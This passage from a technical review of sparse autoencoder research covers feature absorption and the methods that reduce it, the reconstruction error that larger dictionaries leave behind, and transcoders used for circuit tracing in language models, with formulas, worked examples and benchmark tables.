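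The improvement from rebalancing is consistent with hedging in standard Matryoshka autoencoders, but lower inner weights also let the full dictionary reconstruct activations better, which alone could improve some scores. The case against Matryoshka is therefore strong in theory and in toy models but less direct in language models. An inner latent can fire on all the right tokens even if its direction has other features mixed into it. A researcher who uses the latent only as a detector may hardly notice, but one who adds or removes its direction would also change those other features.

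### Penalizing similar directions

Some later methods are meant to reduce absorption without nested dictionaries. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that absorption makes latents more alike. In the parent-and-child example, the two latents are at right angles when there is no absorption, so their cosine similarity is 0. When the child latent absorbs the parent feature, it points along (0.71, 0.71), and its similarity to the parent latent rises to 0.71.

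The method adds a penalty to BatchTopK. The penalty is the square of each latent's highest cosine similarity to any other latent, averaged over the dictionary. In the example, it is 0 for separate latents and 0.5 for absorbing ones. Comparing every pair in a dictionary of 65,536 latents would take too long, so each training step randomly divides the latents into eight chunks and compares only those in the same chunk.

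At an L0 of 70 on Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues found 65 percent less absorption in their design than in traditional ones. Its reconstruction was slightly worse than BatchTopK's, but it explained about 2 percent more variance than Matryoshka.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a term for how the latents fire across a batch of tokens. For each latent i, they find the latent j with the most similar direction. The penalty is

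```
average over i of   ρ² ( ‖Z_i‖ + ‖Z_j‖ )
```

where ρ is the cosine similarity, or 0 if this is negative. ‖Z_i‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared strengths over the batch. Jin and colleagues argue that dividing a concept between two latents increases the sum in brackets, so minimizing it should make the model use one latent consistently.

That holds when the parent usually occurs without the child. If the parent is present on 40 tokens in a batch and the child on 2 of them, absorption raises the sum from 7.7 to 8.2. But if the child is present on 24 of them, as in the running example, absorption lowers the sum from 11.2 to 10.9. The penalty still discourages absorption in that case, because ρ² rises from 0 to 0.5, but this is the same pressure towards right angles as in OrtSAE. Jin and colleagues found that their argument's condition held for 88 percent of 4,555 absorbing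 pairs in real dictionaries.

Unlike Matryoshka, both methods use a penalty that pushes latents apart even when they represent real features of the language model that have similar directions. This makes the dictionary less faithful to the model, a risk that Jin and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

### Absorption scores for Matryoshka and its rivals

Jin and colleagues trained all four designs themselves and tested them with SAEBench at an L0 of 100. The table lists each design's absorption score, where lower is better. The first row shows the average of five training runs.

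| Activations and training text | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, twice as much text | 0.215 | 0.024 | 0.106 | 0.065 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, more varied text | 0.192 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.109 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 0.147 | 0.035 | 0.098 | 0.041 |
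| Qwen3 8B, layer 20 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Matryoshka has the lowest score in every row except the last, where even BatchTopK shows almost no absorption. In the repeated runs, the 95 percent confidence intervals for Matryoshka and C²R do not overlap. Jin and colleagues acknowledge Matryoshka's lead in their main results but call C²R the best on absorption when they summarize the repeated runs. Because they were promoting a different method, their figures are good independent evidence that Matryoshka reduces absorption. The figures also extend that evidence to a second layer and two larger language models. Like all the other scores here, these figures concern only the first letters of words.

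The newer designs differ little in their splitting scores. Covering all 26 letters in Llama 3 8B took 31 latents with BatchTopK, 29 with Matryoshka, and 27 with either OrtSAE or C²R. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka needed 32, while OrtSAE and C²R needed 33 each. In Qwen3 8B, all four designs needed 29.

Jin and colleagues prefer C²R because Matryoshka reconstructs activations less well. Zeroing an activation damages the model's predictions, and they measure how much of that damage a reconstruction avoids. In the repeated runs, the figure was 95.97 percent for Matryoshka and 96.28 percent for C²R, so Matryoshka left about 8 percent more damage. In layer 20, the two were equal. This loss seems small for someone who wants latents without gaps, although Matryoshka also adds much more to the training time than OrtSAE and C²R do. Jin and colleagues combined their penalty with TopK, OrtSAE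 and AbsTopK, and absorption fell in all three, but they did not try it with Matryoshka.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, build on Matryoshka training, mainly to find latents that stay useful from one training run to the next. After each run, they estimate how much each latent in the smallest dictionary affects the language model's predictions, and keep the fewest latents that account for 90 percent of the total estimated effect. The next run starts with the encoder directions of these latents, keeps them fixed, and trains everything else from scratch. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had survived both of the last two selections.

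Martin-Linares and Ling report less absorption than with standard Matryoshka when they train new dictionaries around this core. In their main comparison, the limit on the number of active latents applies only outside the core, which gives the new design extra active latents. They found similar overall trends when the limit covered the whole dictionary. At the lowest L0 levels, the latents of the main version were much harder to interpret than those of standard Matryoshka.

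### Adoption in public collections

Most researchers use autoencoders that others have trained, so the design of public collections matters more in practice than the best score in a paper. Karvonen and colleagues found the usual trade-off in the first Gemma Scope, in dictionaries of up to 1 million latents. Wider dictionaries captured more detail, but their general latents were less reliable, so users had to choose between the two.

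Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, which it released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models. The company said in its announcement that the technique helps autoencoders find more useful concepts and corrects flaws found in the first Gemma Scope. Karvonen and colleagues had already included Matryoshka autoencoders in the public SAEBench collection, and Martin-Linares and Ling used one as the starting point for their own method.

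## Dark matter, the error that larger dictionaries leave behind (2024 to 2026)

Matryoshka training reduces absorption but makes reconstruction slightly less accurate, and reconstruction was already a weak point of much larger dictionaries. OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary scored 98.2 percent on loss recovered, but replacing GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions lowered GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with 10 percent of the computing power.

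### Why the two figures differ so much

Both figures describe the same increase in prediction loss, but they compare it with different things. In the first section's example of loss recovered, the reconstruction raised the loss from 3 to 3.2. Zeroing the activations raised it to 13, so the reconstruction scored 98 percent.

The compute figure compares that extra 0.2 with the reduction in loss a developer gets by training with more compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so these reductions are small. If a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2, the reconstruction cancels that entire improvement. Gao and colleagues prefer this figure, which makes small increases in loss look large but compares them with differences between real language models.

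### The constant term in the scaling laws

A wider dictionary reconstructs activations better, so the obvious remedy is to add latents. If the error followed a simple power law, every tenfold increase in width would cut it by the same proportion, and it would approach zero. But the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted include a constant, which keeps the error above zero. For GPT-4, with n latents of which k are active, their formula is:

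```
error  =  exp( −0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n )
          +  exp( −1.32 − 0.085 ln k )
```

Only the first line of the formula depends on the dictionary's width. With 32 active latents (k = 32) and a width of 16 million, the first line comes to about 0.10 and the second to 0.20. Two thirds of the error would therefore remain in any wider dictionary with the same k. Raising k to 256 lowers the second line only to 0.17. The formula applies only when k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions in the activation.

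Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a similar curve to dictionaries from Gemma Scope. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at an L0 of about 60, the fraction of variance unexplained was:

```
unexplained  =  0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

n = 16,000:       0.186 + 0.126  =  0.312
n = 1,000,000:    0.186 + 0.034  =  0.220
```

Making the dictionary about 60 times wider removes less than a third of the error. According to the fit, widening it further could remove at most another 3.4 percentage points.

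This floor of 0.186 is an extrapolation, because the widest dictionary in the collection has about 1 million latents and none of the dictionaries comes close to the floor. A power law without a floor can pass through the same two endpoints. At 131,000 latents, it gives 0.26 and the fit with a floor gives 0.25. At a billion latents, they give 0.12 and 0.19. Choosing between these predictions therefore depends on small differences within the measured range.

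Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometric Wall* that Gemma Scope dictionaries of different widths received different amounts of training, which adds to the uncertainty. The curves therefore describe this collection rather than fully trained dictionaries. They could estimate a floor at only six of the 68 layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, because the other layers have dictionaries of too few widths.

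A floor that holds at every width is also impossible in principle because, as the first section explained, an unlimited dictionary could contain a latent for every possible activation and reconstruct all of them. The constant is better understood as error that falls too slowly for the decline to show up at the widths anyone has trained. Shi and colleagues likewise caution that the constant describes a fitted curve and does not prove that every method must leave this error.

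### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues examined the error, which is the activation minus its reconstruction, in JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and TopK dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. Their results therefore concern the hard-threshold designs of 2024. They collected about 247,000 activations, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text because those are easier to reconstruct. They then fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them and tested on the rest.

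The first regression predicted the squared length of the error from the activation, and explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation, depending on the dictionary. Outside the first few layers, this was far better than predicting it from the token's identity or the activation's length. Some activations are therefore reliably harder to reconstruct than others, and larger dictionaries mostly have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

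The second regression predicted the whole error vector. It explained 15 to 72 percent of the variation, averaged over the vector's coordinates. The share was lower for dictionaries with more latents or a higher L0.

Linearly predictable error suggests that the dictionary is missing whole directions, while the rest may come from what the autoencoder does to an activation. For example, suppose an activation (x₁, x₂) contains two features at right angles, and the dictionary has a latent only for the first. The error is (0, x₂), which a linear map can compute exactly from the activation. Now suppose the dictionary has both latents, but the second has a threshold of 0.63. The error is 0.5 when x₂ is 0.5 but 0 when x₂ is 0.7, and no linear map can reproduce that jump.

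Shrinkage would also leave a predictable error, but that error would point in the same direction as the activation. The predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so shrinkage cannot account for most of them.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues used the second regression to split the error in two. Linear error is the part that the regression predicts, and nonlinear error is what remains. In the middle layers they studied most closely, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B it was 0.122 of the variance. Combined with the fitted curve, this gives three components:

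| Part of the unexplained variance | 16,000 latents | 1 million latents | Extrapolated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, falls with width | 0.126 | 0.034 | 0 |
| Linear, does not fall | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Nonlinear | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Total | 0.312 | 0.220 | 0.186 |

In other layers, nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries got wider, although this finding is based on fewer dictionaries. The error also fell when more latents were active.

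To test whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features, but they are small.

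Engels and colleagues think that nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes that the autoencoder introduces. To test this, they treated a dictionary's reconstructions as real activations, so that the features were known, and added noise either to these activations or to the autoencoder's output. Their estimates of the two amounts of noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But when they built the artificial activations from random vectors instead, the method failed even without added noise. The split therefore depends on how the model's features are arranged, which nobody knows for real activations.

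To test whether choosing latents better would reduce the error, Engels and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which selects latents one at a time to reduce the error on each activation. With the same number of active latents, total error fell by only 3 to 5 percent, and nonlinear error barely changed. Dictionaries trained on earlier parts of the network could predict at most about 10 percent of the total error.

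Adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction would reduce the unexplained variance to 0.122, but the added part would be a dense mixture of the activation's numbers, with no latents to interpret.

### Features too rare to have a latent

Part of the error probably comes from features that the dictionary has not learned yet. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how this can produce a power law. Suppose that every feature needs one latent, and that a missing feature adds an error of 1 whenever it occurs. The best dictionary of N latents then covers the N most common features:

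```
frequency of the i-th most common feature:   proportional to i^−(1+α)
error from all features after the N-th:      proportional to N^−α
```

If this explains the falling part of the Gemma 2 9B curve, α is about 0.32, and ten times as many latents would roughly halve the error from missing features. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet support the idea, since they learned concepts approximately in order of frequency in text. The shrinking linear error in the table fits it too.

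However, rare features do not easily explain the constant, because in this model every new latent captures another feature and the error keeps falling towards zero.

### Dense components

A sparse dictionary is badly suited to anything that is present on every token and spread over many directions, and random noise is the extreme case. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on pure noise and found that the error fell in proportion to about n^(−0.04), where n is the number of latents, compared with n^(−0.26) for activations from GPT-2 small. Ten times as many latents would cut the error by 45 percent on the activations but by only 9 percent on noise. If activations contain some noise, their error would fall at first and then flatten as latents are added, which matches the observed curve.

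This shows that noise could produce the constant, but not that it does. Engels and colleagues include a dense component in their model of activations, and leave open whether it is noise or information in a form that a dictionary cannot represent. The difference matters because losing noise would do little harm. Their replacement tests suggest that the leftover is more than harmless noise, because adding either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

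### Curved features

A latent adds a multiple of one fixed direction, but some concepts seem to need more than one dimension. Days of the week, for example, form a circle in the activations of some language models, with Sunday next to Monday. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold.

A dictionary can represent a circle in two ways. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point exactly if two of them may fire at once. Alternatively, many latents can each cover a short arc, with only one firing at a time. The second solution is sparser, but it leaves an error because each arc is curved. When only one latent can fire, four evenly spaced latents leave 18 percent of the variance unexplained, eight leave 5 percent and sixteen leave 1.3 percent.

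Almost all of this error would count as nonlinear. With eight latents, the error depends on where the point lies within its arc, and the best linear map can predict only about 5 percent of it. Curved features are therefore a plausible source of the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found.

Michaud and colleagues describe a further risk. Covering a shape, or manifold, with more dimensions takes many more latents, so its error may fall slowly as the dictionary grows. If the manifold is also common, training may keep adding latents to it instead of learning rare features. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the manifold.

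It is unknown whether real dictionaries behave like this. The simulation assumes that error on the manifold falls more slowly than error from missing features. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the centre, adding latents soon stopped helping. If features in language models vary in the same way, manifolds may use up few latents.

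In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and studied concepts such as age, temperature, colour and day of the week. The shapes these concepts form in the model's activations affect its behaviour. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's answers changed just as gradually.

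For each concept, Bhalla and colleagues added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average across the five designs, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions that the concept's shape occupies. A dictionary that had captured the shape compactly would have needed only a few latents. None of the five designs was made to represent curved shapes. When the concept was years, some latents fired on years with the same final digit, while others tracked the decade.

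The result is stronger evidence about how dictionaries divide concepts than about the error they leave. Bhalla and colleagues analyzed only dictionaries that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. In these, the shape was mostly present but scattered over many overlapping latents. They partly reassembled it by grouping latents based on which ones often or rarely fire together. This recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, but they regard the method as a workaround.

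Zaher and colleagues connect curvature to the error more directly by comparing 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries with two properties of the activations at each layer. Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which nearby activations can vary, and curvature is how quickly the activations bend away from a flat surface. A few active latents can only represent points on a flat surface, so curvature should cause an error.

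Intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together in language models, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial manifolds on which they could vary each separately. They trained TopK autoencoders with 256 to 4,096 latents on these manifolds. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 82 percent of the differences in how fast the error fell as width increased, and curvature for 9 percent. For the error left at the largest width, curvature accounted for 51 percent and dimension for 23 percent. The autoencoders reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

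The evidence from real activations is thinner. In each Gemma model, the three layers with an estimated floor had higher floors where curvature and dimension were higher. Three layers would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the layers of both models would do so one time in 36. Zaher and colleagues call this suggestive and do not claim that the error would survive at unlimited width. Shi and colleagues make the same point about curvature in general. The circle illustrates it, because its error with one active latent keeps shrinking as latents are added to the dictionary, though it never disappears.

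### Whether the errors do unusual harm

An error of a given size can be harmless or serious, depending on its direction. Early in 2024, tests on GPT-2 small seemed to show that sparse autoencoders make especially harmful errors. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Some researchers called the errors pathological, because dictionaries seemed to systematically lose the information that matters most to the model's predictions.

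Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replied that the result depends on how the random direction is chosen. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A direction drawn uniformly from the whole space lies mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary, and the model probably responds little to changes along these. A fair comparison needs random changes that resemble real differences between activations.

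An earlier attempt at such a baseline was flawed because it moved each activation towards another one, which also subtracts part of the original activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* improved the baseline by using a direction that does not depend on the original, which Engels and colleagues describe as the difference between two random activations. Compared with this baseline, the errors no longer changed GPT-2's predictions by an unusual amount.

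The reply removes the reason to think the errors are uniquely harmful, at least in GPT-2. They still do harm, since a realistic change of the same size also disturbs the model. This agrees with the finding that both parts of the error matter roughly in proportion to their size. Circuit analyses, which trace how a model reaches an answer, therefore have to include the error as separate nodes.

A related experiment suggests that how latents combine matters, not only how strong each one is. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Giorgi Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations by adding latents together. Real activations have a plateau around them, a region where small changes barely affect the output. The artificial activations lacked these plateaus, even when they copied the latents' statistics and the angles between them.

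### A direction that hides the error

In some models, the usual measure greatly understates the error. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a few extremely large numbers make activations vary mostly along one direction. In the middle layers, this direction carried 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance. Autoencoders reconstruct it almost perfectly, so nearly all of their error lies elsewhere:

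```
unexplained outside the direction  ≈  unexplained overall / (1 − w)
```

Here w is the main direction's share of the variance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, about 0.11 percent of the variance lies outside that direction. A dictionary explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction. Across the models, the dictionaries missed 12 to 33 percent of this remainder.

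How much this affects other results depends on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the large values occur mainly on the first token, and excluding it reduces the direction's share from 97 to 3 percent. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share stays at 99.7 percent. For Gemma Scope 2, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained fraction outside the direction was about 2.1 times the overall unexplained fraction.

Their remedy is to remove the direction from the activations, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add the direction back to the reconstruction unchanged. This is a simple form of the separate channel for dense parts of the activation that Engels and colleagues had suggested. At the same number of active latents, the remedy reduced the error outside the direction by 33.9 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B, from about 33 to 22 percent of the variance there. In the other models they tested, the reduction was only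 0.8 to 4.9 percent. The reconstructions also did up to 44 percent less damage to the models' predictions.

Delisle and Tan used small dictionaries, with four latents for each dimension of the activation, and drew their activations from only 5 million tokens. Wider dictionaries with more training would presumably leave less error, so these percentages don't estimate the lowest error possible. But the small gains outside Qwen suggest that one dominant direction is rarely the main reason for the missing variance.

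## Transcoders and the attempt to explain computation (2024 to 2026)

Even a sparse autoencoder that reconstructed a language model's activations perfectly would describe them at only one point, so it would not show how the model gets from the latents there to the latents at a later point. Transcoders are an attempt to show this. A transcoder is trained to predict a layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its own input.

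### Why links between latents change with the input

Most language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons that respond nonlinearly. Roughly, each neuron's output stays near zero until its input passes a threshold.

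The thresholds of the MLP's neurons make it hard to say how a latent before the MLP affects one after it. Suppose latent A acts on latent B through a single neuron whose output is ReLU(u − 2), where u is A's strength plus whatever other latents contribute. If the others contribute nothing, raising A's strength from 1 to 1.5 leaves the neuron's output at zero and has no effect on B. If they contribute 3, the same change raises the output by 0.5. A's effect on B therefore depends on the rest of the text, and a real latent acts through many neurons at once.

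Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the problem with a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence can show that this latent helps activate a later one in that sentence, but not whether English surnames would also help activate the later latent, or whether the Polish latent sometimes fires without any effect. Averaging over many sentences gives a general answer but loses what happened in each.

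### A fixed weight between two latents

A transcoder has almost the same form as the 2023 autoencoder, but a different target:

```
strengths:   z = ReLU( E x + c )
output:      ŷ = D z + b
loss:        ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖²  +  λ ‖z‖₁
```

Here x is the MLP's input, and the transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's output. After training, it can stand in for the MLP, with its latents in place of the neurons. A latent in an earlier transcoder adds its decoder direction to the residual stream, and the encoder of a later transcoder reads it from there:

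```
contribution  =  strength of the earlier latent
                 × ( its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder row )
```

The first factor changes with the input, but the second is a fixed weight. For example, suppose A has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), and B has the encoder row (2, 1) and a bias of −2. The weight is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

| A's strength | Fixed weight | Contribution to B | B's strength if nothing else contributes |
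|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

B still has its own threshold, so the weight predicts B's value before ReLU.

Researchers can read such weights without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues compared one latent's encoder row with the starting vector of every token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent detects Eastern European surnames.

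The fixed weights cover only the direct path between two latents. Information that passes from one token to another also depends on the attention pattern, which changes with the text. Many weights also have no practical effect. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, checked weights against about 150 million tokens of text and found that many of even the largest positive weights joined latents that never fired on the same token.

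### The faults that transcoders inherit

Dunefsky and colleagues proposed transcoders to deal with the problem that links between features change with the input, but the design does not address the older faults. Transcoders can still suffer from shrinkage under an L1 penalty, dead latents and absorption, for the same reasons as autoencoders.

Few studies have measured these faults directly in transcoders. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran SAEBench on two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, one a transcoder and the other an autoencoder trained on the same MLP's output. Both had about 16,000 latents and an L0 of roughly 90 to 100.

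| Measure | Autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption (± two standard errors) | 0.087 ± 0.173 | 0.025 ± 0.116 |
| Live latents | 98.8% | 100% |
| Variance explained | 69.9% | 63.7% |

The transcoder scored better on absorption, but the uncertainty is much larger than the difference. A low score is also weak evidence of good latents, because an MLP with random weights scored 0.007. Dead latents were rare in both dictionaries.

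The evidence on splitting is mixed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report that neither splitting nor absorption appeared by default in the transcoders they trained. Ameisen and colleagues, however, found splitting in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no latent that fired on all of them. Latents also became less general as the dictionary grew. They suggest that a hierarchical design such as Matryoshka might help.

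### Conflicting comparisons with autoencoders

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and autoencoders with several penalty weights on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the MLP's output with each one's and measured how much worse the language model predicted text. At a given L0, transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders.

They also judged 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random autoencoder latents from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the autoencoder latents interpretable, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the interpretable latents, 16 from the autoencoder but only 6 from the transcoder seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context.

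*Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's collection, reports the opposite result for prediction. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than autoencoders did at the same L0. The paper suggests that transcoders may work less well on larger models or on Gemma's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the input. It also suggests that JumpReLU may help autoencoders more than transcoders, or that one of the two studies may contain an implementation error.

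The transcoder should be at some disadvantage, because the autoencoder has an easier task. The autoencoder receives the same output it has to reconstruct, while the transcoder must compute that output from the input in a single sparse step.

A third comparison favours transcoders on different grounds. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to replace autoencoders trained on MLP outputs with transcoders or skip transcoders. A skip transcoder adds a linear shortcut from input to output:

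```
ŷ  =  D z + b + W x
```

The matrix W starts at zero and trains with the other parameters. If part of the MLP's output is a linear function of its input, the shortcut can supply that part and leave the rest to the latents. The shortcut has no latents to interpret. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), which builds on this work, reports that both kinds of transcoder scored higher on average for interpretability than autoencoders. Ordinary transcoders sometimes reconstructed less well than autoencoders, and the shortcut fixed this without lowering the interpretability scores.

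These results conflict less than they seem to, because a transcoder can have clearer latents and still imitate the MLP less accurately. Ye and colleagues found this combination in Gemma 2 2B. One rater, who did not know where the latents came from, could interpret 27 of 50 transcoder latents but only 15 of 50 autoencoder latents. Most of the extra ones responded to surface patterns such as a particular word, while 11 transcoder latents and 9 autoencoder latents responded to broader concepts. The results do disagree about reconstruction, where Dunefsky and colleagues used older and mostly smaller models than Gemma 2 2B.

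*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors, so the directions that a transcoder or autoencoder learns can be checked against the true ones. A transcoder trained on this model had an error 3.8 times lower than an autoencoder's, and its decoder directions were 52.6 percent more similar to the true vectors. But this MLP works much like a transcoder, with a few active units that each add a fixed vector, so the result may not hold for ordinary models.

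### Cross-layer transcoders and circuit tracing

With a transcoder for every MLP, researchers can trace a circuit, the chain of steps by which a model reaches an answer. These chains are often long because a model tends to strengthen the same information in layer after layer. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path consisting only of latents for Copenhagen.

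Their cross-layer transcoder shortens these chains. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

```
output of MLP 3:   ŷ₃  =  D₁→₃ z₁  +  D₂→₃ z₂  +  D₃→₃ z₃
```

Here z₁ holds the strengths of the first layer's latents, and D₁→₃ holds the directions they write to the third layer. A single Copenhagen latent can now replace the whole chain. This design multiplies the number of decoder parameters by about half the number of layers, or roughly 16 in a model with 32 layers.

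The training loss adds up the squared errors of all the MLPs, plus a penalty for each active latent:

```
penalty  =  λ tanh( c · length of all the latent's decoder directions joined together · strength )
```

The tanh function rises and then levels off, so making a strong latent stronger barely increases the penalty. This should limit shrinkage, but it also brings the penalty closer to a count of active latents, and such a count favours absorption more than L1 does.

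Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the small model left 11.5 percent of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained, with an L0 of 88. The largest for Haiku left 21.7 percent unexplained, with an L0 of 235.

They then built attribution graphs, which show how active latents lead to an output on one prompt. The strength of a link is a latent's activation multiplied by its weight to the next latent, with the attention pattern held fixed. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a path from Dallas latents through Texas latents to latents that promote the word "Austin". When they suppressed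 the Texas latents in the real model and activated California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

Two months later, Anthropic released open-source circuit tracing tools (2025). Some later work uses a separate transcoder for each layer instead of the cross-layer design. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, traces circuits in Qwen 3 models this way.

### Error nodes and replacement scores

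When transcoders replace every MLP, their errors build up from layer to layer. With the largest cross-layer transcoder from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts. Other studies report much better agreement. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a version of Qwen 3 0.6B with transcoders matched the original on 98.7 percent of tokens. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), replacing all 12 MLPs of an image model preserved 90.2 percent of its top choices. Both studies used narrow sets of prompts or images. Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so small errors could easily change the answer.

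To study a particular prompt, researchers add back what the transcoder misses. If an MLP's true output is (3, 2) and the transcoder gives (2.5, 1), an error node supplies the remaining (0.5, 1). With attention also fixed, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original. These corrections guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right.

An error node affects later latents, but nothing in the graph leads into it. For example, a later latent with the encoder row (1, 1) would receive 3.5 from the transcoder and 1.5 from the error node, so 30 percent of its input would come from a source that nobody can interpret or trace.

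Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from latents or tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the output. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

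| With 10 million latents | Separate transcoder per layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The path lengths explain most of the gap between the two replacement scores. If each step has a completeness of c, a path of n steps avoids every error node with a share of about cⁿ:

```
separate transcoders:      0.78^3.7  ≈  0.40
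cross-layer transcoder:    0.80^2.3  ≈  0.60
```

This rough calculation nearly reproduces both scores. The cross-layer design explains each step only slightly better, and most of its advantage comes from having fewer steps. Having fewer steps is a real improvement only if the model does not depend on the ones left out.

Error nodes sometimes make it impossible to tell what caused a model's output. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal.

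Holding attention fixed also hides some of the model's computation. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph led back to the letter of the correct option but did not show how the model had picked that option, because the choice took place in the attention layers.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even for those prompts the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

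### Whether a transcoder computes results as the model does

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs by a different method from the MLP's own, in which case it lacks what researchers call mechanistic faithfulness. This risk is new because a transcoder is meant to explain how the MLP computes its outputs, whereas an autoencoder only describes what an activation contains, even if it does so in an odd way.

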